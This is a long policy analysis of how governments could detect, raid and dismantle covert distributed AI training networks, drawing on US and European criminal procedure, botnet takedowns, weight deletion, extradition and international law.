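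The order seems reasonable, but the ratings should depend on the size of the run. A "high" rating for whistleblowers is plausible if a private network has hundreds of staff, but too generous if it has only a dozen. The rating for registries assumes that most chips are registered and that their locations can be verified, which is not yet true anywhere. The measures also support one another. A registry forces an evader to obtain chips illegally, which involves more people who might report it, and inspectors can use those reports to decide where to go.

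### Few owners and many older chips

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told the publication Transformer in 2025 that fears about decentralised training were overstated, because few organisations could build a hidden network. Only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity to train the largest models, even when they combined several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies would know who was renting the rest. Anyone else would need a great deal of money, scarce chips and conspicuous new fibre-optic cables.

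This argument is still strong for the largest commercial runs. It is weaker for a ban with a fixed limit, because the limit may be far below the size of those dozen companies' runs. Training Covenant-72B required no special cables, and a run with a little more than twice its computation would exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

Chips already in use are the larger gap. Most cannot prove their location, and their makers can add that ability only if the chip already has suitable firmware. Rahman expects the gap to last for the useful life of today's hardware, though he does not say how many chips are involved. Older chips also remain useful for training. Some of the cheapest networks in his simulations use the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020.

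A registry that covered 99.9% of the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents would still miss 15,700, enough for 28 networks of the size Rahman calculates for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. The network for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need about 75,000, more than the registry would miss. MIRI's expectation that registration would leave "little room" to hide chips is therefore justified for very large runs but too optimistic for smaller ones.

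Some governments are starting to collect the necessary information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The longer a government waits to record who has the existing chips, the more of them will have changed hands without any record.

### Privacy and false accusations

All these methods collect information about people who have done nothing wrong. A registry lists valuable equipment and its location, which would interest thieves and foreign spies. Customer checks reveal which companies are developing new products. Detailed electricity records show when people are at home.

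American court rulings limit how the government could scan homes for hidden nodes. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to point a heat camera at a house to look for lamps used to grow cannabis. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city was conducting a search when it recorded residents' electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed the practice because the city was managing its power supply, but warned that it might rule differently if police had easy access to the data.

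Location checks can be less intrusive. The Heritage Foundation argues that timing a chip's reply can confirm where it is without sending any of the owner's data. Foreign governments may still object. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips contained location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that the chips had any kill switch or back door. Buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Chinese ones, which a US registry would not cover.

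False accusations are a more direct harm. In the example with 10,000 sites, guilty sites are so rare that 94% of the sites on the list would be innocent, even though the screening is right 95% of the time. About 17 of the 18 inspections would disrupt a lawful business. The burden that Rahman calls "low" is low for society as a whole, but not for the firms that inspectors visit.

Rewards could encourage more false reports, since a dismissed employee or a competitor might report a lawful company in the hope of payment or revenge. The US bill pays only for original information that leads to a fine, so an invented report should earn nothing, but it could still start an investigation. A fair scheme would penalise people who lie and require officials to check a report against registry and purchase records before they visit. It would also let owners clear themselves quickly by showing what their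 chips had been running, preferably to an inspector bound to secrecy.

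## Seizing and dismantling an unlawful network

Once a training run is a crime, police can search premises, intercept messages, arrest people, freeze money and take machines. Each step requires a different amount of proof. The table gives the main standards in US federal law.

| Step | What the government must show | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the addresses a node contacts | A prosecutor's certification that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation | A list of servers and other nodes |
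| Search warrant | Probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is at the site | Chips, software, logs and weights |
| Interception of messages | Probable cause, and a reason why ordinary methods would not work | Evidence of who gives orders and what they know |
| Arrest | Probable cause to believe that the person committed a crime | Custody of people who could restart the run |
| Freezing of funds | Probable cause to believe that a court could forfeit the money | An end to payments |
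| Forfeiture without a conviction | More likely than not, the property had a substantial connection to the crime | Permanent ownership of the chips |
| Forfeiture after a conviction | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt; then, more likely than not, a link between the property and the crime | Permanent ownership of the chips |

Probable cause means a fair probability, which is much less than a conviction requires.

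How many of these steps investigators can take depends on how the ban is worded. US investigators can intercept data passing between computers when investigating any federal felony, but they can tap phone calls only for offences on a statutory list. Forfeiture also requires a statute authorising it. If legislators made illegal training a minor regulatory offence, police would be able to get little more than search warrants and address records.

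Some of these rules differ in European countries. German police can search a suspect's premises on an initial suspicion, but they need specific facts pointing to the evidence before they search anyone else's. In the United States the same standard applies to both, as the Supreme Court held in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978). In serious cases, and with a judge's permission, Dutch police can break into a suspect's computer and block access to data on it. Forfeiture is often harder in Europe. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to allow confiscation without a conviction in limited cases, such as when the suspect has died or fled, and some countries allow it more broadly.

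### Operators, hosts and hijacked machines

Police can seize a knowing operator's chips as evidence during a search, and prosecutors can later ask a court to forfeit them. At Rahman's prices, each node in the network for 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $900,000, so forfeiture would be a heavy penalty. The US Constitution limits such penalties. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a man who had failed to report that he was taking it out of the country, because the loss was grossly disproportionate to the offence. An operator who had only registered some chips late could make the same argument, but one who had knowingly trained a forbidden model probably could not.

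A landlord or cloud company that knew nothing of the crime has more protection. When the government seeks forfeiture without a conviction, an owner keeps the property by proving that it did not know of the crime, or that it did everything reasonable to stop the crime after finding out. Police often don't need to take a cloud company's machines, because they can require the company to preserve a customer's data for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, and then to hand over a copy. A judge can forbid the company from telling the customer.

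Copying also spares the host's other customers. When US authorities shut down the file-storage service Megaupload in 2012, people who had stored lawful files there lost access to them. One of them, who filmed school sports in Ohio, spent years asking a court to return his videos.

The owner of a hijacked machine is a victim of the network. In 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had broken into AI servers through a weakness in Ray, a program that divides work among machines, and had used some of them to mine cryptocurrency. Someone could steal computing power for training in the same way, although the owners of expensive AI chips would probably notice months of heavy use. Police should copy the evidence, remove the intruder's software and leave the machine in place. If they seize it, the owner can ask the court for its return.

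### Mapping the network from one node

An investigation may begin with a secret search of a single node. A US judge can allow officers to enter secretly, copy the disks and wait up to 30 days, or longer with an extension, before telling the owner. The judge must find that immediate notice could do harm, for instance by prompting someone to destroy evidence.

The copy should show how large the model is, how much text it will train on and where the software sends its updates, but it may not prove the offence. Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one node may be unable to show that it belongs to a distributed run. The run's size is also hard to prove. In his network for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, each of the 34 nodes would perform only about 8 × 10²³ operations in two years, below the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Prosecutors would need the training schedule or records from other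 nodes to prove the total.

Investigators can then record which addresses the node contacts at each synchronisation. If a server combines the updates, its logs should list every node. If the nodes pass updates around a ring, each node contacts only its neighbours, so investigators have to repeat the work at each one. Operators can also route traffic through relay services that hide their addresses, as Rahman notes. Investigators would then need records from each relay.

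Mapping an unlawful network can take longer than the training. Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners spent nearly two years mapping Emotet, a criminal network of hacked computers, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*. A six-month training run would have finished long before then. Authorities would therefore do better to act once they have located the coordinator, the checkpoint storage and most of the computing capacity, even if some nodes remain unknown.

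### How an early raid warns the others

A node that police switch off will miss the next synchronisation. Covenant-72B synchronised about every 21 minutes, so a coordinator with a similar system would know within half an hour that a node had gone. The coordinator might mistake a single missing node for a breakdown. Rahman cites a rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours at Meta. At that rate, a network with 544 chips would have a failure about every four days, but three failures on the same day only about once in 400 days.

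An arrested operator's silence is a clearer sign of a raid than the loss of their machine. Someone in custody cannot answer messages or send the all-clear signal that the organisers may have agreed on. If that signal fails to arrive, the coordinator can move the checkpoints and tell the other operators to hide their chips and wipe their disks.

An operator could quickly save the model and leave with it. Rahman's model for this network has 160 billion weights, which at 16 bits each take up 320 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Copying them to a fast drive would take minutes, while uploading them at 100 megabits per second would take about seven hours.

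### Acting at every site at once

Police can search many sites at once. In June 2021, after the FBI had secretly run an encrypted phone service called Anom and read criminals' messages, police in 16 countries made more than 700 searches within a few days. They could readily raid 34 nodes, or the roughly 170 that Rahman expects under a memory limit. They could not raid all 4,706 nodes of his largest network on the same day, so they would have to disable it mainly by targeting its servers, connections and money.

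A sensible order for the day would be:

1. Hosting companies copy the coordinator's servers and the checkpoint storage, then lock the coordinator out.
2. Police take control of the servers' internet addresses, so that nodes looking for instructions reach police machines.
3. Internet providers disconnect the known nodes under a court order.
4. Teams enter the sites, make arrests and copy the memory of each running machine before switching it off.
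5. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges freeze the organisers' accounts.

The first four steps should begin within minutes of one another, before the next synchronisation reveals that something is wrong. The servers come first because an organiser could delete their contents from anywhere.

Cutting the electricity at the start would be a mistake, because operators often encrypt their disks and the key may exist only in the memory of a running machine. In 2013 FBI agents arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, in a public library and took his laptop while he was still logged in.

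Police might prefer to run the coordinator's servers for a while. In 2017 Dutch police secretly operated another drug market, Hansa, for about four weeks and collected information about its users. Each week that police ran a training network, however, would bring the forbidden model closer to completion. They could accept the nodes' updates and discard them, but the operators might notice that the model had stopped improving.

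Restarting the training after the raids would require a checkpoint, chips, money and someone who understood the software. Courts can keep the organisers in custody or ban them from using large computers while they await trial. Governments often auction forfeited property, so a front company could buy the chips back. Destroying the chips would prevent this. In 2021 Malaysian police crushed 1,069 Bitcoin mining machines with a steamroller after raids over stolen electricity. But AI chips are useful for lawful work, so it would make more sense to sell them to a registered data centre.

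### Botnet takedowns

No police force is publicly known to have dismantled a covert training network. The best-documented precedents are operations against botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely.

| Botnet | US legal authority | Infected computers | Countries taking part | Later recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus (2014) | Civil restraining order | 500,000 to 1 million | More than 10 | New variant in July 2014 |
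| Emotet (2021) | Warrants for remote searches | 1.6 million | 8 | Active again by November 2021 |
| Qakbot (2023) | Warrants covering infected computers, servers and money | More than 700,000 | 7 | New emails in December 2023 |
| Sality (2026) | Seizure of internet domains | More than 15,000; up to 1 million at its peak | 4 | Too early to judge |

GameOver Zeus was a network of infected computers that stole banking passwords. The computers passed instructions directly to one another, so closing a server would not have stopped the network. By one estimate, reported by the law firm Hunton (2014), a quarter of the computers were in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) credited authorities in more than ten countries with helping against the network. The department secretly asked a Pennsylvania court for an emergency order, without the defendants present, and the FBI gave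 sworn evidence in *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson* (Peterson, 2014). Private experts then helped carry out the order, according to *GameOver* (2014) by CrowdStrike, a security firm that took part.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* relies on statutes that let the government seek court orders to stop continuing fraud and illegal wiretapping. Forbidden AI training is neither fraud nor wiretapping, so a ban would need its own clause authorizing urgent injunctions.

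The Emotet botnet depended on servers, which police used to disrupt it. Investigators outside the United States replaced a file on one server, and infected computers downloaded the new file as a routine update. It changed the malware's encryption keys and its list of servers, which cut the criminals off. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* gives the worldwide count of infected computers, and Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists the eight countries that took part.

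The Qakbot operation went further by removing the malware. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers and used them to make infected computers download an uninstaller. Krebs on Security's *U.S. Hacks QakBot, Quietly Removes Botnet Infections* (2023) links to separate warrant applications for the uninstaller, the American servers and the criminals' cryptocurrency. Courthouse News reported that authorities seized 52 servers and more than $8.6 million. Industrial Cyber's *FBI, Justice Department launch multinational cyber takedown of Qakbot botnet* (2023) lists the seven countries that took part.

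Sality, a network of infected computers, is the strongest recent case because it had survived for 23 years and had come to operate without a central server. Each computer kept a list of others it could contact and checked every 40 minutes whether they still answered. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the company made the computers drop the real entries from these lists and added its own machines. From 31 August 2026, they could reach only CrowdStrike's machines, and the criminal running the network could no longer reach the infected computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announces domain seizures in the United States and action in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, but does not mention a court order for CrowdStrike's part.

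Reported sizes of the Sality botnet vary widely. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports more than 11 million infected devices. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports more than 11 million internet addresses, many of which can belong to the same device over the years, and a peak of up to a million machines.

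Several of these botnets came back in some form. Researchers found a new version of GameOver Zeus within six weeks, though it no longer used the peer-to-peer network. Emotet also resurfaced, as the journalist Greig notes, and Microsoft reported a small new Qakbot campaign less than four months after the takedown.

Arresting a botnet's operator seems to help keep it down. Kelihos lost its connections in September 2011 but returned in a new version in January 2012, according to TechRepublic's *FBI-Led Global Effort Takes Down Massive Qakbot Botnet*. In 2017 the FBI took it over again while Spanish police arrested its operator, and it did not make a similar comeback. Other criminals can still copy a botnet's methods. By the time US authorities disrupted four botnets in March 2026, rivals had already copied the way one of them spread, Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge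 DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) argues that governments should carry out takedowns at a steady and faster pace because operators must constantly rebuild their networks.

### Remote searches under Rule 41

A federal judge in the United States can normally authorise searches only within their own judicial district, one of 94 in the country. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed two further exceptions since December 2016. If someone has used technical means to hide a computer's location, one judge can authorise a remote search of it. In a hacking investigation, one judge can also issue a warrant for computers that have been damaged without authorisation and are in five or more districts. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) explains that investigators often could not tell which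 court to ask, because more people were hiding their location online.

The five-district exception covers botnets and would also cover a training network on hijacked servers. It probably would not cover a network whose operators had installed the software themselves, since nobody had damaged their machines without permission. The exception for concealed computers could help police find nodes that hide behind relays, but they would still need a warrant from a judge in each district to enter the buildings. Getting those warrants is manageable for 34 nodes, and Congress could extend the five-district exception if police needed to search willing operators' machines remotely.

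Civil liberties groups opposed the changes. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016) argues that one warrant for many unidentified computers does not describe the place to be searched, as the Constitution requires. Investigators might also choose the most lenient judge or enter a computer in another country. Because remote entry exploits weaknesses in a machine's defences, it could damage fragile systems in hospitals or power grids. The group proposed letting police search remotely only to locate a computer and then go to the appropriate court.

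That limit would have prevented most of the botnet operations, but it would suit training networks well, since police have to visit the nodes anyway to take the chips. It would also avoid the risk of installing police software on a server running lawful work for other customers.

The FBI has tried to keep its changes to private computers small. In *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, Newman (2021) asked for 14 days to send Emotet's victims the replacement file. The warrant did not let agents read the victims' own data or take any physical property. Rule 41 mentions searching, seizing and copying but not installing software, so the application described the malware's keys and server lists as information that the FBI would seize. The amended rule, published in draft by U.S. Courts (2015), also requires officers to make reasonable efforts to give notice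 of a remote search.

Courts continue to approve such operations. In November 2026 the government removed malware from more than 100 servers, many of them presumably belonging to innocent website owners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Victims have little reason to challenge a free repair, but an operator who lost months of training would have a strong reason to challenge a takedown. A case about a training network could therefore be the first serious court test of how much police may change on a private machine.

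### How far the comparison holds

The main difference between a botnet and an unlawful training network is consent. Botnet victims want the malware gone, and internet providers help the police find it, whereas the operator of a training node would reinstall the software, block the police file or disconnect the machine. Remote removal was slow even with unwitting victims. By 19 February 2021, more than three weeks into the Emotet operation, only about 2,000 of the 45,000 infected American computers had received the police file.

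A training network may also be harder to infiltrate. Computers infected with Sality accepted any machine that answered in the right format, and Sality's author could not easily update them. A covert coordinator can give each operator a cryptographic key, reject machines without one, and send out software fixes within hours. CrowdStrike's method would work only if investigators obtained valid keys, perhaps from a seized node or an informant.

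In other respects a training network is easier to dismantle than a botnet. Criminals can infect new computers at almost no cost, so losing 10,000 machines barely affects a botnet of a million. A training network has perhaps a few dozen nodes, each worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and police can physically remove them. A botnet's computers can also sit idle for months until someone reconnects them, whereas a training run makes no shared progress while its nodes are disconnected from each other.

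The botnet cases are good evidence that police in many countries can take over servers on the same day, even when the network has no central server. But they give little reason to think that police could stop a training run by remote control alone. Police would also need to arrest operators who wanted to continue and seize their chips.

### Seizing and deleting the weights

Rule 41 counts information as property, so a warrant can cover a model's weights as well as the disk that holds them. But if police seize one node's copy, copies remain on all the other nodes, and perhaps in checkpoint storage and on the organisers' own drives.

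A legislature could make it a crime to possess the weights of an illegally trained model. The weights would then be contraband, like counterfeit money, and police could seize them from anyone, including people who had no part in the training. Such a law would face the same free-speech objections as other restrictions on code, and it would achieve little once someone had published the weights.

Investigators can verify deletion on a drive they control by filling it completely with random data and then reading that data back, because a full drive has no room for the old contents. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a version of this method for small devices in 2010. Hidden spare capacity can defeat the test on modern drives, so physically destroying them is safer. Neither method can rule out another copy elsewhere. Logs may record every checkpoint the software saved, but not necessarily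 what an operator later copied manually.

The police would also have copies of the forbidden model. Prosecutors must usually keep evidence until the trial and any appeals are over, which can take years. They could keep one encrypted copy offline, divide the key among several officials and destroy the other copies once the defence had examined them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already ordered companies to delete models built with data they had obtained or used unlawfully, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum settled charges that it had misled users about facial recognition. It had 90 days to delete the models it had developed from their photos and had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC obtained similar orders against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and against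 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops.

These orders show that American regulators think a wrongdoer can be made to give up a model along with the data used to train it. They are a weaker precedent for dismantling a covert network. The companies agreed to them in settlements, so courts have hardly tested the FTC's power to impose them. Each company was also identifiable, had a business to protect and had not shared its model, and the FTC relied largely on the company's word that it had deleted the model.

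The threat of prison would give a criminal court more leverage over an organiser. Prosecutors could offer a shorter sentence in return for a list of every known copy of the model and the passwords to access them, and withdraw the offer if another copy turned up. Organisers who wanted the model to survive might still accept prison and keep one copy hidden.

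## When the machines or operators are in another country

A court can normally order searches and seizures only in its own country, so no single court can seize all of a network spread over several countries. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, designed a file store around that limit in *The Eternity Service* (1996). He wanted to make it hopeless to repeat what the Church of Scientology had done a year earlier, when it used copyright law to raid an internet site in the United States, then an internet provider in Amsterdam, then an anonymous email service in Finland.

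In Anderson's simplest design, the owner of a file pays 100 servers around the world to keep a copy. The owner remembers ten of them, chosen at random, and destroys the record of the other 90. A court could force the owner to name the ten and make them delete the file, but 90 copies would remain on servers that nobody could list. The service would have "no head office which could be coerced or corrupted". Anderson also thought an effective worldwide ban unlikely, because governments rarely all agree on anything.

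This design would suit a finished model well, because a model is a file and a file survives if one server keeps it. A training run, however, needs most of its nodes to keep working. Suppose a network has 100 equal nodes spread evenly over ten countries, and nine of the governments shut down their share. A file stored using Anderson's design would be safe in the tenth country, but a training run would have ten nodes left, and the remaining work would take ten times as long.

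Training also needs scarce hardware. Anderson considered building his service on tamper-resistant devices but noted that export controls would slow their spread, so he looked for mathematical methods that ordinary computers could run. Nobody has a comparable substitute for AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms make most of the special memory that AI chips use. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips without waiting for the rest of the world.

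Governments could do much less about chips already sold than about future sales, and the number of countries that could host the training is growing. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) cites an index that in January 2026 counted nearly 130 national projects in more than 50 countries to build AI free of foreign control.

### Four kinds of host state

A government's options for dealing with a foreign node depend mainly on how the host state, the country where the node is located, treats the training. In the table, the government that wants to stop the run has already banned it at home.

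| Status in the host state | Extradition and legal assistance | Has the host broken a duty? | Lawful pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No extradition; usually no searches; voluntary help possible | No, unless a treaty obliges it to ban the run | Diplomacy, chip controls, sanctions, visa bans |
| Unlawful, but hidden from the host | Both available | No, if it acts once it knows | Little needed; shared intelligence and joint raids |
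| Unlawful, but tolerated | Available on paper, rarely in practice | Yes, if a treaty obliges it to enforce the ban; otherwise doubtful | As for lawful training, plus countermeasures if it has broken a treaty |
| Run by the host | Neither | Only if it has accepted a limit | As for tolerated training |

Of these networks, a hidden one is the easiest for foreign governments to stop once someone has found it. Police have been able to take down botnets in many countries on the same day largely because hacking is a crime almost everywhere. A network in a country that allows the training is much harder to stop, even though it is easy to find, and it can openly recruit operators who have left countries that ban it.

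A single network may fall into several rows. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. For prohibited research, it makes each state responsible for the part carried out in its own territory. A ban on training would need the same rule, because otherwise each government could say the forbidden act took place somewhere else.

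If the coordinator is in the government's own country and only the nodes are abroad, the government needs less foreign help. It can prosecute the coordinator under its own law and seize the servers that combine the updates.

### Asking for evidence and suspects

A state normally extradites a suspect only if the act is a crime in both countries, a rule called dual criminality. Most treaties also require a possible sentence of at least a year. The two laws can use different words, because judges look at what the person did and largely ignore what each country calls the offence, but both laws must prohibit the training run in question. If one country bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and another bans it above 10²⁵, someone who organises a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the second country has committed no crime there, and the first country cannot have them extradited. Governments that want to cooperate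 should therefore agree on the threshold as well as the ban itself.

Extradition can be very slow even between friendly countries. In January 2012 New Zealand police arrested Kim Dotcom, the founder of Megaupload, at the request of the United States. He argued that his alleged conduct was not an extraditable crime in New Zealand. In 2020 New Zealand's Supreme Court ruled against him on 12 of 13 counts, and the justice minister signed the extradition order in August 2024. American authorities had closed the service at the start of the case, without waiting for his extradition, by seizing its domain names and cutting off its American servers.

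Some suspects will never be extradited. China and Russia do not hand over their own citizens, and the United States has no extradition treaty with either country. Prosecutors can usually only charge such people and wait for them to travel abroad.

Legal assistance, in which one state collects evidence for another, is often easier to get. Many treaties allow a state to hand over records or question a willing witness even if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, but let it refuse to search premises or seize property in such cases. In 2013 a panel appointed by the US president found that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfill foreign requests, which would be too slow to help stop a six-month training run.

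The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, would widen the group of countries that help one another. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Its members must keep a contact point open 24 hours a day and help to preserve electronic evidence. The convention does not list AI training as an offence, but its rules on sharing electronic evidence cover any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country that set the maximum for illegal training at three years would therefore be unable to use those rules. Members may still refuse a request when the act is not a crime under their own law.

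Two other arrangements avoid part of the problem. Within the European Union, a court asked to surrender a suspect to another member state cannot require that the act also be a crime in its own country, provided the offence falls into one of 32 categories and the requesting country allows a prison sentence of three years or more for it. One category is "computer-related crime", and a prosecutor could argue that it includes forbidden training. In the United States, the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American cloud companies to produce data they control even when the server is abroad. US investigators could therefore use a warrant to obtain the logs and checkpoints of a foreign node on an American company's machines without any request to the host state, though not those of a node in a privately owned building.

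### What a host state owes its neighbours

In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. It held Albania responsible after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. This duty does not cover everything that other governments dislike, so a government that objects to foreign training would have to name a right that the training violates, which is difficult.

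A treaty that banned such training runs would give a government legal grounds to demand that another country stop one. Without a treaty, the nearest precedent is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941. The tribunal ordered Canada to pay for damage that fumes from a Canadian smelter had done to farms in the United States, but it required serious harm and clear evidence of it. A half-trained model has harmed nobody, so a government would have to rely on predictions about what the finished model might do. Experts disagree about those predictions, and a court probably would not accept them as clear evidence.

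A state is directly responsible for a training run if its officials carry it out, or if private operators act on its instructions or under its control. Tolerating a private run does not make it an act of the state, but publicly approving it might. After students occupied the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. The International Court of Justice treated the occupation as an act of the state once Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to prolong it. A state could likewise become directly responsible for a private training network if its president publicly adopted it.

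### Chips, money and visas

A government that gets no help from the host state can still decide what it sells, whom its banks serve and who may enter its territory. International lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful steps retorsion. A government can take them without an earlier wrong by the other state, even if the training is legal there. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervention, although it did breach a treaty between the two countries. Trade agreements can limit this freedom, but most contain an exception for national security.

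Chip controls are the most specific of these measures. The United States claims authority over some foreign-made chips if their manufacture depends on American technology. After the United States applied this rule to Huawei in May 2020, TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, although the factory was in Taiwan and the customer was in China. The United States could use the same rule to deny new chips to a foreign operator or a whole country.

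Ansari points out that export controls depend on officials being able to check how a buyer uses the chips, notice when a dealer in a third country passes them on, and stop people from renting equivalent machines or combining weaker ones. The controls themselves do not provide these abilities, and distributed training exploits all of these gaps. The cheapest illegal network in Rahman's simulations needs only 32 chips, which a smuggler could carry in a van. China also makes its own AI chips, so American controls would have limited effect on a network that the Chinese government wanted to protect.

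Sanctions can reach operators who already have their chips. They freeze any property the operator has in the sanctioning country and forbid that country's companies to deal with the operator. A government may also threaten to cut foreign banks off from its currency if they keep a sanctioned customer. The Tornado Cash ruling, which held that software no one can own could not be sanctioned as property, would not protect a training node, because the hardware has an owner.

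Sanctions on companies that rent servers to criminals have had mixed results. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company whose machines had supported ransomware attacks. Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline the same week. That July the United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group. Aeza moved much of its infrastructure to a new British company, which the authorities identified and sanctioned in November. The sanctions did real damage where a friendly police force could reach the machines. Elsewhere, governments had to pursue hosts as they moved, and each round took months. Moving repeatedly would be harder for a training network than for a web host, because the network needs expensive chips and can't switch to cheap servers.

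Visa bans are even weaker, but they may matter to engineers who want to study, work or attend conferences abroad. Governments can also use them against officials who protect a network, without harming the rest of the population.

### What the Security Council could order

The UN Security Council can make one group's policy binding on every country. It must first determine that there is a threat to international peace. It can then order measures short of force, which under Article 41 of the UN Charter include interrupting "means of communication". So the Council could in principle order all states to disconnect the known nodes of a training network.

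The UN Security Council could also remove the dual criminality problem. Resolution 1540 (2004) required every state to pass laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI would require every country to criminalise large unauthorised training runs. A country that then refused to act would be breaking a binding duty.

However, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto such a decision, which rules out action against a run by the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, and probably against one by a close ally. Agreement can also weaken over time. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea kept building nuclear weapons, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

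### Countermeasures, and whether a state may break into a foreign node

A state injured by another state's breach of international law may respond with a countermeasure, which is an act that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty or freezing the other state's assets. A countermeasure must be intended to make the other state comply, proportionate, and reversible as far as possible, and it cannot involve military force. The injured state should normally ask the other to stop before taking countermeasures.

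A state can take countermeasures only against another state that has broken a duty. If a private network is hidden from its host state, or the host never agreed to ban training, the host has broken no duty. The remaining justification is necessity, which requires a grave and imminent danger and no other way to avert it. Kurosaki calls this plea narrow and contested. It would be hard to show that a training run with a year left poses an imminent danger.

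States disagree about whether a government needs any justification to enter a foreign computer. Everyone agrees that a cyber operation can be unlawful if it does as much damage as a bomb, but there is no such agreement about less damaging operations, such as copying a node's files. Kurosaki, a professor of international law in Japan, divides states into three camps. The table applies their positions to a privately owned training node; the last three columns are inferences from what each camp has said about other targets.

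| Position | Who holds it | Copying a node's files | Secretly corrupting its updates | Disabling the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access violates sovereignty | The African Union and France | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Only certain effects violate sovereignty | Most Western states | No violation | Disputed | Probably a violation |
| No separate rule of sovereignty yet exists for cyberspace | Britain | No violation | No violation | Violation only if it coerces the state |
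| No firm position | The United States | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The effects that count for the second group are physical damage, loss of function and interference with the work of government. This list comes largely from the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide that legal experts wrote at a NATO-accredited centre. Britain and the United States make up the third group and want to keep their freedom to operate in other countries' networks.

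Kurosaki argues that this freedom now has serious drawbacks. A spy who copies a model's weights damages nothing, and an attacker who poisons the training data may cause harm that nobody can prove for months. Neither act clearly breaks the rules that Britain and the United States prefer, although both governments now describe AI infrastructure as a strategic asset. He thinks customary law is moving towards the African Union's position, which 55 states support.

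That forecast may be too confident. Customary law depends on what states do as well as what they say, and the states with the most skilled hackers still break into foreign networks. Kurosaki replies that China and Russia deny such intrusions and claim no right to commit them, so the rule still stands. That is a fair legal point, but the rule gives a training network little protection in practice, because the strongest states keep breaking it while denying that they do.

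Under the strict view, an intelligence agency could not lawfully copy the address list from a foreign node without the host's consent, even to warn the host about it. The British view would allow the copying, but it would also leave other governments just as free to interfere with lawful training in Britain.

The rules on force are much clearer. The UN Charter forbids using force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent. Training a model is not an armed attack, and it is hard to argue that an unfinished model makes one imminent.

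### How the draft agreement would treat outsiders

Scher and colleagues think a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but the halt wasn't enforced elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore rewards countries that join and penalizes those that stay out.

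Only members of the coalition could own or operate AI chips on a scale that might lead to superintelligence. Requests to buy these chips from a member would be approved by default if they came from another member and refused by default if they came from a non-member. Anyone selling ordinary processors to a non-member would also need authorisation, even for types dating back to about 2011. Phones, laptops and many cars contain such chips, so this rule could put great pressure on a country that refused to join. Non-members could still rent monitored machines in member countries over the internet, unless the coalition forbade that too.

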